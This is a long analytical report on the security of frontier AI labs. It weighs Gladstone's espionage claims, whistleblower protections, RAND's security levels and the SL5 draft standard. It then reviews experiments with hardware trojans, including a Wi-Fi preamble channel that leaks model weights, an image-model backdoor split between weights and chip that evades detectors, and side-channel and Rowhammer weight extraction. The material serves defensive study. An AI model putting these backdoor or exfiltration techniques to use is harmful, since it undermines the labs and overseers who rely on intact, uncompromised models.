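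The estimate of a six-month shutdown deserves a better grade because it came from the site's own security lead and fits the long back-orders for parts. The brothers add that the government could use special powers to shorten the wait considerably, which would make the estimate less certain for a site the government considered vital.

### From "could be entered" to "has been entered"

The claim that China has penetrated every lab also becomes firmer with repetition. The 2025 report attributes it only to the former defence official, who gave it as his own assessment. He then spoke of legislators grasping the "potential for compromise", which is a weaker claim. In the executive summary, Harris and Harris state his assessment as their own without mentioning him. In the conclusion, they write that China is "already spying on all our top labs", without the qualifier "almost certainly".

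Two of their other arguments also infer that something happened from how easily it could have happened. They recommend assuming that the Chinese government knows every algorithmic secret that American labs hold, because the secrets clearly aren't hard to steal. They also reason that China probably knew about the OpenAI flaws, because news of them had reached Gladstone. This reasoning is sensible for planning defences, since an engineer designing a secure site should assume that the attacker is well informed, but it is a poor way to establish what China has already done, because an intelligence service may lack the time, people or interest to exploit every opening.

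The word "all" makes the claim even harder to support. If there are five frontier labs and China has a 90% chance of having penetrated each, independently of the others, the chance that it has penetrated all five is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. Being 95% sure about all five would require being about 99% sure about each. The chances are not really independent, and the combined figure is higher because a service good enough to enter one lab is more likely to succeed at the next, but supporting the claim would still require knowing something about every lab.

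"Penetrated" could also describe very different situations, from a lab with one talkative employee to one where a foreign service can copy weights whenever it likes.

A narrower claim would score much higher. Harris and Harris point to public cases that include a phishing campaign against OpenAI employees and a former Google engineer whom US prosecutors charged with stealing AI trade secrets. The Google case concerns an actual theft rather than an attempt, and together the two cases would justify a score of at least 2 for the statement that people working for Chinese interests have obtained secrets from an American AI developer.

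### Objections to Gladstone's method

Witnesses who agree to talk may be more worried, or angrier, than colleagues who stay silent. Interviewing many people doesn't correct this bias, and a high total can mislead readers about how many people support a particular claim. Krietzberg, in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, examined the first Gladstone report, which gave odds of 4% to 20% that AI would cause "global and irreversible effects". The report drew on more than 200 interviews, but Harris later said that only five to ten people had supplied those odds. That estimate concerned AI in general, but the same problem applies to claims about espionage. The 2025 report draws on more than 100 interviews, but its claim about compromised software libraries rests on one specialist.

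The brothers took some steps to check for bias. They compared what 12 current and former lab researchers said about losing control of AI, and found no noticeable difference between those with a financial interest in a lab and those without one. They also recorded that some current OpenAI employees disagreed with a former colleague's scathing view of the company's board. It would have been valuable to make a similar comparison of the espionage claims, between people who left a lab happily and people who left after a dispute.

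Many of the witnesses probably also know one another. Harris and Harris call the Silicon Valley gossip mill "surprisingly reliable", but a suspicion about China can spread through it until it seems to have a dozen sources. The running joke about "the leading Chinese AI lab" might be an example. Yet the pair's closeness to that circle also produced one of the best pieces of evidence in the report, a first-hand account from two named people. They write that they were receiving updates on the labs' confidential training runs as early as 2020, when they were independent researchers. Their account shows that secrets were reaching outsiders who had no spy agency behind them, though not that China received the same information.

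Critics can also point to money. According to Krietzberg, the State Department paid $250,000 for the first report, and Mark Beall, who co-wrote it, left Gladstone to start a political fundraising group that launched the day the report came out. The second report repeatedly offers readers further briefings. A firm that advises governments on a danger benefits when they take it seriously. But the labs have the opposite interest, so ignoring everyone with a stake would leave few informed people to ask. The brothers also conceded that most American labs had somewhat improved their security since the first report, which weakened their case a little. David Bader, a data scientist interviewed by Krietzberg, thought the first report contained plenty of hype but agreed with its proposal to safeguard the AI supply chain.

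The redactions are the hardest problem. Gladstone can reasonably refuse to publish a cheap way to shut down a data centre, and the people who described the attacks asked it to withhold the components and techniques. But readers can't check the redacted passages for errors. Gladstone could let a few independent engineers with security clearances read the full text and publish a short verdict on each redacted claim. They could say whether the attack would work, what it would cost and whether the proposed fix would stop it, without describing the method.

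Gladstone's defenders can also reply that companies rarely announce a breach they can keep quiet. Harris and Harris link to an account of one such case, in which a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023 and took details from staff discussions about the company's technology. OpenAI told its employees and board, but the public found out only in July 2024, when The New York Times reported it. So a lack of public confirmation counts for little against Gladstone's claims, but it doesn't support them either, because a lab that had never suffered a breach would also have none to announce.

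### What an insider may lawfully say

Most lab employees sign a confidentiality agreement, which forbids them to reveal the company's private information. Some have also been asked to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids even criticism based entirely on public facts. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, although this put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. He and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

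American trade-secret law has the same gap. Since 2016, federal law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Stealing trade secrets for a foreign government is a federal crime, so an employee who suspects espionage can take the evidence to the FBI. An employee who has seen only weak passwords and an unrepaired server is less clearly protected, because poor security may not be illegal. The protection does not cover disclosures to journalists or to private firms such as Gladstone.

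The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill now before Congress, would close much of this gap. Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with five other senators from both parties. It would protect reports of an "AI security vulnerability", defined as any lapse in security that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire state-of-the-art AI by theft or other means. Both OpenAI flaws would fit that definition, even if nobody had used them. Reports of espionage would generally qualify too, because the bill also covers violations of federal law connected with AI development.

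The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors. Its definition of an employer is not limited to AI companies, so it should also cover an engineer at a firmware supplier who finds a way into a lab's servers. Workers could report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or managers with the power to act. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, and go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and workers could not sign these rights away in an employment contract.

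The bill covers reports of sabotage less well. It defines a security vulnerability in terms of someone acquiring AI, and a tampered cooling controller could shut down a data centre without letting anyone do that. A technician who reported one would have to rely on the bill's other protections, which cover reports of broken laws or of dangers that AI itself poses.

Senator Chuck Grassley's office announced in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written to Bill Cassidy, who chairs the committee responsible for the bill. The groups argued that severance and confidentiality agreements discourage AI workers from speaking even to Congress. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower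 Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees who report that a frontier developer has broken the law's rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law covers weak security indirectly, because large developers must publish a plan that includes how they protect unreleased model weights, and an employee can report a company that fails to follow its plan. The theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" under the law only if it leads to death or injury, so a theft by a foreign service that caused neither would not count.

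SB 53's new protections also apply only to employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards critics had wanted. A researcher who found a flaw while doing other work might not qualify, and neither would a contractor's repair technician.

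The European Union's AI Office opened an online channel in November 2025 where insiders can report AI companies that break the EU's AI Act, anonymously if they wish. The Act requires companies with the most capable models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure, so a report about an unguarded data centre would fit this channel better than either American measure. If a foreign spy stole from a company, the company could be in breach for poor protection that made the theft possible, though not for the theft itself. EU rules against retaliation have covered such reports since August 2026, but they would do little for someone who loses a job in San Francisco.

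| Law or channel | Weak security at a lab | Suspected foreign espionage |
|---|---|---|
| US trade-secret protection | Only if the weakness may break a law | Yes |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Yes, if someone could acquire advanced AI through it | Yes, in most cases |
| California's SB 53 | Indirectly, through the lab's published plan | Only if it involves a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53 |
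| EU reporting channel | Yes, for the most capable models | Indirectly, through the company's failure to protect the model |

None of the American measures protects someone who goes to the press. EU law protects them only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report or the public faces imminent danger.

An insider can also use the company's own reporting channel, but a good written policy may have little effect in practice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rated Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonably well but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The reviewers also urged the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to establish and publicise a whistleblower policy.

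### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, allegedly for leaking. In a June interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had written an internal memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or important research. He said that after a serious security incident a few weeks later, he shared the memo with some board members, and the company gave him a formal warning for doing so.

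Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a document about safety and security planning that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed sensitive material first, and that sharing ideas this way was normal at OpenAI. He also said the company told him the security memo was the reason it had dismissed him instead of giving him another warning.

An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised, but that they had not led to his departure. She also disputed his description of OpenAI's security, including the 2023 breach. She said the company had dealt with the breach and reported it to its board before he joined.

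Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agree that he raised security concerns but disagree about why he lost his job, and each has an obvious interest in its own version. He knows first-hand what the company told him, while OpenAI's managers know how they reached the decision. The written warning, the dismissal letter and the document he sent out would probably settle most of the dispute. Harris and Harris mention both the memo and the alleged leak, but the passage that follows is redacted, so readers can't tell whether the brothers had any further evidence.

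Grassley's bill would very probably have protected showing the memo to the board, because a board member can act on a security lapse. It would not have protected sending a document to three outside researchers. An employer could then say it dismissed the worker for the unprotected disclosure, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

### What anonymous insiders have disclosed

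AIWI tracked 30 selected anonymous disclosures about AI companies between March 2025 and February 2026, and 16 of them concerned AI safety. By its count, more people or groups came forward anonymously in that year than had done so under their own names in nearly a decade. The number of insiders behind each of the 16 ranged from one to more than 30. Most took their concerns to the press, where American law protects them least.

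None of the 16 cases AIWI selected concerns foreign espionage, stolen weights or a tampered component. This is only limited evidence of safety, because AIWI did not try to count every disclosure. Perhaps a dozen people in a security team would also know about an intrusion, compared with the hundreds of employees who can see product decisions. Those people can lawfully report an intrusion to the FBI, and they have good reasons to do so quietly.

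The list does include an example of well-checked testimony. In 2025 an anonymous Meta employee gave Reuters a 200-page internal document that allowed the company's chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was real and revised it. The employee's name and record hardly mattered then, because the document and Meta's reply had established the main facts. The equivalent for a tampered server would be a leaked incident report with a copy of the altered firmware, which the lab or the manufacturer then confirmed.

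## How structured expert judgement ranks supply-chain attacks

Gladstone's witnesses described dangers in their own words, so their warnings are hard to compare. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) asked a panel of experts to judge possible attacks on a common scale. The report lists ways to steal a model's weights, estimates which attackers could carry out each one, and sets out the defences a lab would need.

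### From interviews to scores

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier labs, eight of them in information security. The others were six government security specialists, six experts from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier labs, and two specialists in insider threats. Chip and server makers were not a separate group, so most of the panel probably knew hardware suppliers from the customer's side.

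The researchers also read academic papers, government documents, commercial security reports and press accounts. They listed an attack if they found evidence that someone had carried it out, if several experts testified to cases that weren't public, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely. The final list has 38 attack vectors, or routes towards the weights, in nine categories.

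They then defined five classes of attacker, called operational capacity categories, and matched a security level to each.

| Class | Typical attacker | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies on standard operations | SL4 |
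| OC5 | The most capable states, on the handful of operations they care about most | SL5 |

A foreign service can therefore move from OC4 to OC5 simply by making a lab one of its top priorities.

The experts scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The score roughly represents the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only basic defences. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remained. The researchers showed the experts tentative scores, asked for corrections, and then held workshops where the experts could argue in person. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks, and the final scores are a rough centre of opinion rather than a calculated average.

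The experts had to consider whether an attacker would accept the cost and risk of an attack, so the score reflects willingness as well as ability. A low score may mean that the attack is difficult or that it isn't worth the trouble. Each score also applies to a single operation. If an attack has a 10% chance of success and an attacker makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%.

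### Where suppliers appear on the list

RAND has three entries for supply-chain attacks:

- *Services and equipment the organisation uses*, from GPUs and security keys to printers, chat programs and the wiring in the walls.
- *Code and infrastructure incorporated into the codebase*, such as open-source libraries and development tools.
- *Vendors with access to information*, such as a contractor who configures servers. Hackers based in China used a login stolen from a subcontractor to enter the US government's personnel office, and the breach affected tens of millions of background-check records.

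Two related attacks appear under other headings: deliberate tampering with the supply chain for machine-learning software, and a backdoor planted in the products that control who can log in.

The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed widely about supply-chain attacks. They also agreed more about weak attackers than about states. They therefore agreed least about attacks in which a foreign service tampers with a lab's supplier, and a single number for such an attack would hide much of that disagreement.

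The defences indirectly indicate the ranking, because RAND generally placed each one at the lowest security level whose matching attacker could feasibly carry out the attack it counters. A lab at SL1 checks the reputation of important software before using it. At SL2 it also reviews its suppliers' security, and at SL3 it must choose hardware makers with espionage in mind. This order suggests that the panel expected bad software to threaten a lab before tampered hardware did, although RAND also adjusted the levels for other reasons.

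Many of the national security experts said that most of the top-priority state attacks they knew of had never become public. If so, a count of public cases would make such attacks look rarer and harder than they are. But readers can't check those secret cases or Gladstone's redacted ones. Even a unanimous score of 5 would only mean that an attacker could carry out an attack if it needed to. It would not show how often states tamper with suppliers, or whether any state has reached a frontier lab this way.

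### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 demand

The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL5 must also meet every requirement of the lower four.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Security must match the lab's own if they could access sensitive material | No third party may enter the area that holds the weights | Highly reliable sources must vet hardware makers continuously |
| Hardware | From reviewed makers, avoiding those accused of espionage | Auditors check the source code of all hardware used on devices | Made in-house or recommended by, for example, the national security community |
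| Software | A full inventory, with problem programs blocked | Only approved programs run, and records show how each was built | Written in-house, or developed or recommended by an extremely reliable source |
| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |

A layer counts as independent if the lab believes it would hold even if all the others failed. Independent layers are useful against a tampered part because the lab may never learn which of its products is compromised.

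SL4 is already far from normal practice. RAND named GPUs and network cards as particularly large gaps in hardware auditing, and thought popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because they have so many dependencies. The build records can show that a program came from a particular source file, but not whether the code in that file is malicious.

One SL4 measure works whichever supplier the attacker used. Hardware such as low-capacity cable limits the data that can leave the protected area each year to a small share of the weights' size, perhaps 5%, so a full copy would take 20 years. However, RAND warns that a compressed or partial copy may be good enough, and advises labs to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than their actual size. At the 5% limit, a copy one-tenth the size could be taken out in two years. The attacker might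 also tamper with the limiting hardware. Some experts considered such limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would be ineffective and would seriously disrupt legitimate work.

RAND said in 2024 that no lab could yet achieve SL5. Some of its experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. These two groups would give opposite advice to a lab deciding whether to spend heavily on trusted suppliers.

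### Protecting an idea

Much of this effort would do little to protect a lab's research ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), by a second team at the think tank, adapts the method to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. It lists 44 attack vectors in nine categories and sets out five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), matched to the same classes of attacker.

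Algorithmic ideas can be very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose algorithms were two years behind would need about eight times as much computing power for the same result.

A lab can keep weights on a few guarded servers and limit how fast data leaves them, but an idea may be spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads. No practical limit on outgoing data would stop someone from picking it up from a glance at a screen or a short conversation like those Gladstone's witnesses described.

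Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend compartmentalisation, dividing information so that few people and few devices hold a complete idea. ISL3 adds formal classification of information, separate networks and supplier checks. At ISL4 and ISL5, a lab might also have to compartmentalise its supply chain and restrict researchers' travel, remote work and communication. This could slow research considerably, because researchers make progress partly by discussing each other's ideas.

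The type of asset also affects which suppliers deserve the closest attention. For weights, the most important equipment is the servers that hold them and the devices that control what data leaves the network. A compromised laptop, chat program or video-conferencing service could be just as damaging for ideas, even if it never connects to a GPU.

The participants rated human spying and exploiting weaknesses in a lab's staff and procedures as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, whereas the earlier panel disagreed widely about supply-chain attacks on weights. Very few attackers can alter a chip, but even an amateur can get a careless researcher to talk at a conference.

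### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to turn the top security level into requirements that labs can build to. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), describes an opponent comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, including most hardware measures.

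Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that can stop the server around them from reading their memory. The chips should also encrypt the data passing between them, resist physical tampering, run only signed code and report which firmware they have loaded. Designers must include these features before a chip's design goes to the factory, so it is too late for a buyer to ask for them once the chip is on sale. In their draft, they note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on the server's main processor for memory isolation and code checks.

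Connections between sites must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other. If a foreign service has planted a backdoor in one, the other should still protect the traffic. Gladstone's former intelligence official said that only control of the whole supply chain could guarantee safety. Using two suppliers doesn't provide that guarantee, but it is a practical measure because an attacker would have to compromise both.

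The draft's advice on suppliers largely follows existing NIST guidance. A lab should keep an inventory of components ranked by importance, continuously assess the companies that make them, and buy from several sources where it can. Its contracts should pass security requirements down to subcontractors, and its checks should extend to its suppliers' suppliers and the firms that supply them. Before important hardware is used, inspectors should examine it with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.

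The lab must also test a sample of its AI chips to confirm that their security features work. This could catch a missing or broken feature, but it might easily miss a hidden function that the manufacturer had added to chips outside the sample. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacture can bypass every other protection. They propose that chip makers take anti-tampering measures during design and production, so the lab still has to trust the chip maker.

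The draft treats outside training data as part of the supply chain because it can also carry an attack into the lab. Under its proposal, staff would isolate new data until both software and people had screened it. The draft acknowledges that current screening can't reliably stop a sophisticated attacker.

The target is that by 2028 or 2029 a lab should be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. That may be late, because the draft is mainly meant for a lab that is close to fully automating AI research, and it notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also says that, on the current path, labs will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate its own development.

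The standard is still at version 0.1, a preliminary draft from March 2026. Security leaders from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, but according to the acknowledgements, contributors don't necessarily endorse the document. *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training programme MATS, mentions a next version and work with NIST on voluntary industry standards. Open questions include whether suitable chips will exist in time and whether private companies can vet staff well enough without the government's help.

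### When would a state bother with a supplier?

A foreign service can choose among several routes, and tampering with a supplier is often one of the slower ones.

| Route | What it can provide | Main difficulty for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited employee | Ideas quickly, and weights if internal controls are weak | Finding someone with access who will cooperate and stay unnoticed |
| Remote intrusion | Files, passwords and possibly weights | Getting terabytes out |
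| Distillation | A new model that imitates the original | Making enough queries without being blocked, then paying for training |
| Tampered software | Access to many machines at once | Other users may find the change |
| Tampered hardware | Lasting access, or a way to sabotage the site | Getting the part to the right customer and communicating with it |

In distillation, an attacker asks a model many questions through its normal public service and trains another model on the answers, so no break-in is needed. The attacker doesn't get the original weights and still needs chips to train the imitation. But a state that mainly wants its companies to catch up may find an imitation good enough, and would then have little reason to mount an expensive operation against a chip maker.

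Remote intruders also have many software flaws to exploit. RAND counted almost 30,000 critical vulnerabilities reported over a decade, and state hackers collect others that nobody has reported. Recruiting an employee can be easier than people imagine, because the recruiter can hide that he works for a government. If an employee thinks the lab is too secretive, for example, the recruiter can pose as a campaigner for openness.

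Suppliers become more attractive targets as a lab closes these other routes. The classic example is the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran kept the control systems at its Natanz plant off the internet. According to a Yahoo News account that RAND cites, the attackers set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the plant, and they attacked five vendors first. A lab that disconnects its most valuable servers from outside networks, as SL5 requires, gives a determined state the same reason to try to get in through its suppliers.

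Cost matters less to a state that has already paid for the means of attack. Suppose it controls a firmware supplier because of an earlier operation against telephone companies. Using that supplier against a lab would cost far less than gaining access from scratch, although it would risk exposing both operations. RAND points out more generally that outsiders overestimate the cost of an attack to a state when they include the price of tools the state already owns.

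The attacker's purpose also matters. A tampered cooling controller might shut down a data centre, which distillation can't do and a recruited researcher probably can't either. A state that wanted the option of stopping a rival's work during a crisis would have good reason to attack the supply chain, even if it could get the research more easily another way.

### Judging employees by national origin

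Some argue that labs should keep citizens of rival states away from sensitive work because people are a promising route for attackers. The main security concern is that a rival state could coerce these employees through relatives at home, and RAND cites reports that China intimidates exiles around the world. A lab may also be unable to check records held in a hostile country. The NIST text reproduced in the SL5 draft lists citizenship and nationality among the criteria that buyers can use to screen a supplier's developers.

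The objection is that such a rule treats people as suspects because of where they were born and is a poor way to find spies. RAND's own examples of recruited insiders include Robert Hanssen, who said he spied on the FBI for money, and Ana Montes, whom Cuba recruited through her opposition to US policy in Central America. Both were Americans working in US intelligence. If a lab had 500 employees from a rival state and two were working for that state's spy agency (invented figures), excluding all 500 would punish 498 innocent people and miss any recruit of another nationality. The lab could also lose many of its researchers.

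The coercion argument is still a good reason to limit what any one employee can do. At SL3, RAND would require two people to approve changes to sensitive code and let at most 20 people copy the weights. At SL5, nobody could work alone with the system that holds the weights. These rules make a threatened employee less useful to a foreign service, and they work just as well against someone who was bribed or persuaded. Thiergart and colleagues also propose stricter vetting for employees with more access, though they haven't settled how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard.

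### Theft and sabotage

Harris and Harris criticise RAND's framework for covering theft but not sabotage, and they are right about its scope. RAND says it considered only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. It left out attacks such as poisoned training data because they are less likely to help a thief, though it acknowledges that keeping a model unaltered and available also matters.

The omission is serious for suppliers, because a data centre could meet every SL5 requirement for protecting weights and still depend on an electrical transformer that nobody could replace for a year. One of RAND's SL5 rules also forbids staff from ever breaking security policy to restore service, for example by connecting an outside device to an isolated network to fix an urgent fault. The rule is sensible protection against theft, but a saboteur who caused repeated faults could use it to keep the site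 offline for longer.

Later work covers more of the problem. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who led the original study, proposes a national programme against theft, malicious modification and sabotage. The SL5 Task Force also aims to keep models intact and available. However, its draft leaves some of the choice to the lab, because the building rules depend on whether the lab is trying to stop only the theft of weights and encryption keys or sabotage as well.

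## Experiments with tampered chips and leaking accelerators

RAND's experts disagreed widely about how feasible supply-chain attacks are. Researchers can settle a small part of that dispute by building or designing tampered hardware and measuring what it does. Two teams did this in 2025 for AI accelerators, the chips that speed up AI calculations. Others have measured what untampered accelerators leak.

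### Trigger, payload and the limits of testing

A hardware trojan has a trigger and a payload. The trigger determines when the trojan acts, which may be after a particular input, on a certain date or all the time. The payload does the damage, for example by copying data, changing a result or shutting the chip down. Smith and Ingram list corrupted models, backdoors and stolen information among the possible effects of a trojan in a GPU.

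An attacker at the design stage can work with a readable description of the circuit. An attacker at the fabrication plant has only the layout, and must work out what each part does and find room for the extra circuitry. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) adds a third route for FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits the customer configures after manufacture. The software that generates the configuration can insert the trojan.

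Factory tests check that a chip does what it should, and a trojan with a rare trigger stays inactive during them. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, trying every 64-bit number at a rate of a billion per second would take almost 600 years.

*Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) reviews the other methods of detecting trojans in chips. Inspectors can strip a chip layer by layer and photograph it, but this is slow and expensive and destroys the chip. They can compare its power use and timing with those of a clean chip, but normal differences between chips may hide a small trojan. They can also trace where sensitive data flows in the design. All three methods work best with a trusted reference, such as the original design files, which a buyer rarely has.

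NVIDIA has its own design files, so it could compare finished chips against them. That would help if the trojan was added at the plant, but not if it came from an NVIDIA employee or a licensed block of circuitry, because the design files would contain it too.

### The Sorbonne radio experiment

Barbaza and colleagues at Sorbonne Université in Paris studied small wireless devices that run an AI model on board. They put a trojan into the Wi-Fi transmitter of one programmable radio board, the victim, and used a second board as the eavesdropper.

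Every Wi-Fi transmission starts with a fixed pattern called a preamble, which an ordinary receiver uses to synchronise and then discards. The trojan used eight of the 12 tones in the first part of the preamble to carry one byte of the model. It weakened a tone by 15% to send a 1 and left it unchanged to send a 0. The legitimate receiver made no more errors than usual at 15%, but started to make more at 20%.

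On a busy connection, sending a frame and receiving the acknowledgement takes about 322 microseconds, so the trojan could leak about 3,105 bytes a second. The researchers used that rate to calculate how long it would take to leak each model.

| Model | Task | Size | Time to leak once |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, compressed | Reading handwritten digits | 61 kilobytes | 20 seconds |
| LeNet-5 | Reading handwritten digits | 247 kilobytes | 79 seconds |
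| YOLO11n | Finding objects in pictures | 10 megabytes | 56 minutes |
| Gesture network | Recognising hand and arm movements | 17 megabytes | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| MobileNetV3-Large | Sorting pictures into 1,000 categories | 22 megabytes | 1 hour 58 minutes |

With a strong signal, fewer than one bit in 100 million arrived wrong, and every copy was as accurate as the original. With the weakest signal that still supports fast, reliable Wi-Fi, about seven bits in 10,000 arrived wrong, which badly damaged every copy except the compressed LeNet-5. The trojan broadcasts the weights in a loop, though, so an eavesdropper can record several rounds and take a majority vote on each bit. Nine rounds were enough to restore full accuracy for all the models. For MobileNetV3-Large, recording nine rounds would take almost 18 hours within Wi-Fi range, which is roughly 30 to 50 metres indoors.

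The trojan made the transmitter's circuitry only about 1% larger. But the board had no room for an AI accelerator, so the researchers supplied the weights from outside. They therefore showed that the radio channel works, but not that a trojan can collect weights from a working accelerator without disturbing it. The eavesdropper also had to know the model's architecture in advance. An earlier team had trained a neural network that recognises the channel from recordings, though Barbaza and colleagues expect that detector to be unreliable against a new kind of channel.

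### A backdoor split between model and chip

An ordinary backdoor in an image classifier makes it mislabel any picture that contains a certain mark. The whole rule is in the weights, where an inspector may find it. Amgain and colleagues instead put half of the rule in the chip.

The researchers first altered one or three neurons, the units that compute a model's intermediate values, so that they produced an unusually high value whenever a picture contained a chosen three-by-three-pixel square. Without the tampered chip, the altered model still labelled these pictures correctly. The tampered chip monitored a few bits of the neurons' output, and when the values were high enough, it added a large number to the score of the label the attacker wanted.

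Amgain and colleagues tried this on four standard image collections. On ordinary hardware, the altered model gave the attacker's label to at most 0.6% of the marked pictures. On hardware with the trojan, the one-neuron version did so for all of them and the three-neuron version for 93% to 100%. Accuracy on unmarked pictures fell by less than three percentage points. Two tools for finding backdoored models flagged none of the altered ones, and further training didn't remove the one-neuron backdoor.

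It is less certain that the trojan would escape hardware inspection. Amgain and colleagues used design software to estimate that it would add at most 0.1% to the chip's area and 3.4% to its power use, and argued that inspectors would miss such a small change. They did not run any hardware detection methods to test this. They did try two methods that examine only the tampered system's inputs and outputs, and both did little better than guessing. But these methods also mostly missed a conventional backdoor, so their failure is weak evidence that splitting a backdoor makes it harder to detect.

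The experiment's conditions also differ from those at a frontier lab. Amgain and colleagues excluded commercial GPUs and concentrated on custom chips for small devices, whose manufacturer often receives the customer's model. Their attacker needs to read and change the model's weights. On a general-purpose accelerator, the attacker must also control the software that assigns calculations to circuits, so that the altered neurons run on the tampered circuits. Anyone with that access to a frontier model could already copy it, so a split backdoor would be useful for sabotage or hidden control but not for theft. The attacker would also have to alter the weights again for each new model the lab released.

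A buyer who tests the model on other hardware and the chip with other software could miss this attack, so at least some tests should run the real model on the hardware that will serve it.

### What untampered accelerators leak

Side-channel attacks don't require a trojan, but the attacker needs a sensor or a program close to the chip, and a supplier can put one there. A tampered power supply could record how much current a server draws, and a malicious library could time operations on the server where it runs. A research group in the MATS programme plans to look for such leaks in GPUs, network switches, power supplies and chillers.

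The newest work, *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026), examines how work on one GPU can affect the timing of work on another when both use the same server's memory. A program could use these timing effects to learn something about a program on another GPU without reading the other program's data.

In *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues (2026) found a different timing leak in AMX, an AI accelerator that Intel builds into some of its processors. AMX powers down when idle to save energy, and the resulting delays can reveal whether a particular item was in a model's training data, but not the model's weights. According to NC State University (2025), a full fix requires redesigned hardware, which takes years to reach new processors, and interim software fixes slow the machine or use more power.

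An older leak affects cloud customers who take turns on one GPU. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes *Leaky DNN*, a peer-reviewed study from 2020, in which an attacker measured delays as the GPU switched between users. The attacker used the delays to infer the types and order of the layers in another customer's model. A lab that never shares its GPUs with outsiders avoids this attack, unless one of its own programs is malicious.

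*GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attack that obtains the weights themselves using Rowhammer, a technique that reads certain memory cells so intensively that bits in neighbouring cells flip. An attacker who shares a GPU with the victim can exploit the flipped bits to read all of the GPU's memory, including the weights of a language model running there. The researchers could tell from the copied weights whether the model was a version of Llama 2, Llama 3 or another family. The attack reads memory directly, which avoids the slowness of a side channel, but the thief still has to get the weights out of the building. *CloakLM* (2026) proposes disguising how a model is arranged in GPU memory, which should make a stolen copy harder to reassemble.

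Other researchers used an antenna small enough to hide in a bag to work out the layers and settings of AI models from a GPU's radio emissions, at distances of up to six metres and even through walls. Their system, ModelSpy, is described in Nanowerk's *Single antenna can steal AI model blueprints through walls* (2026). It recovered the models' design but not their weights.

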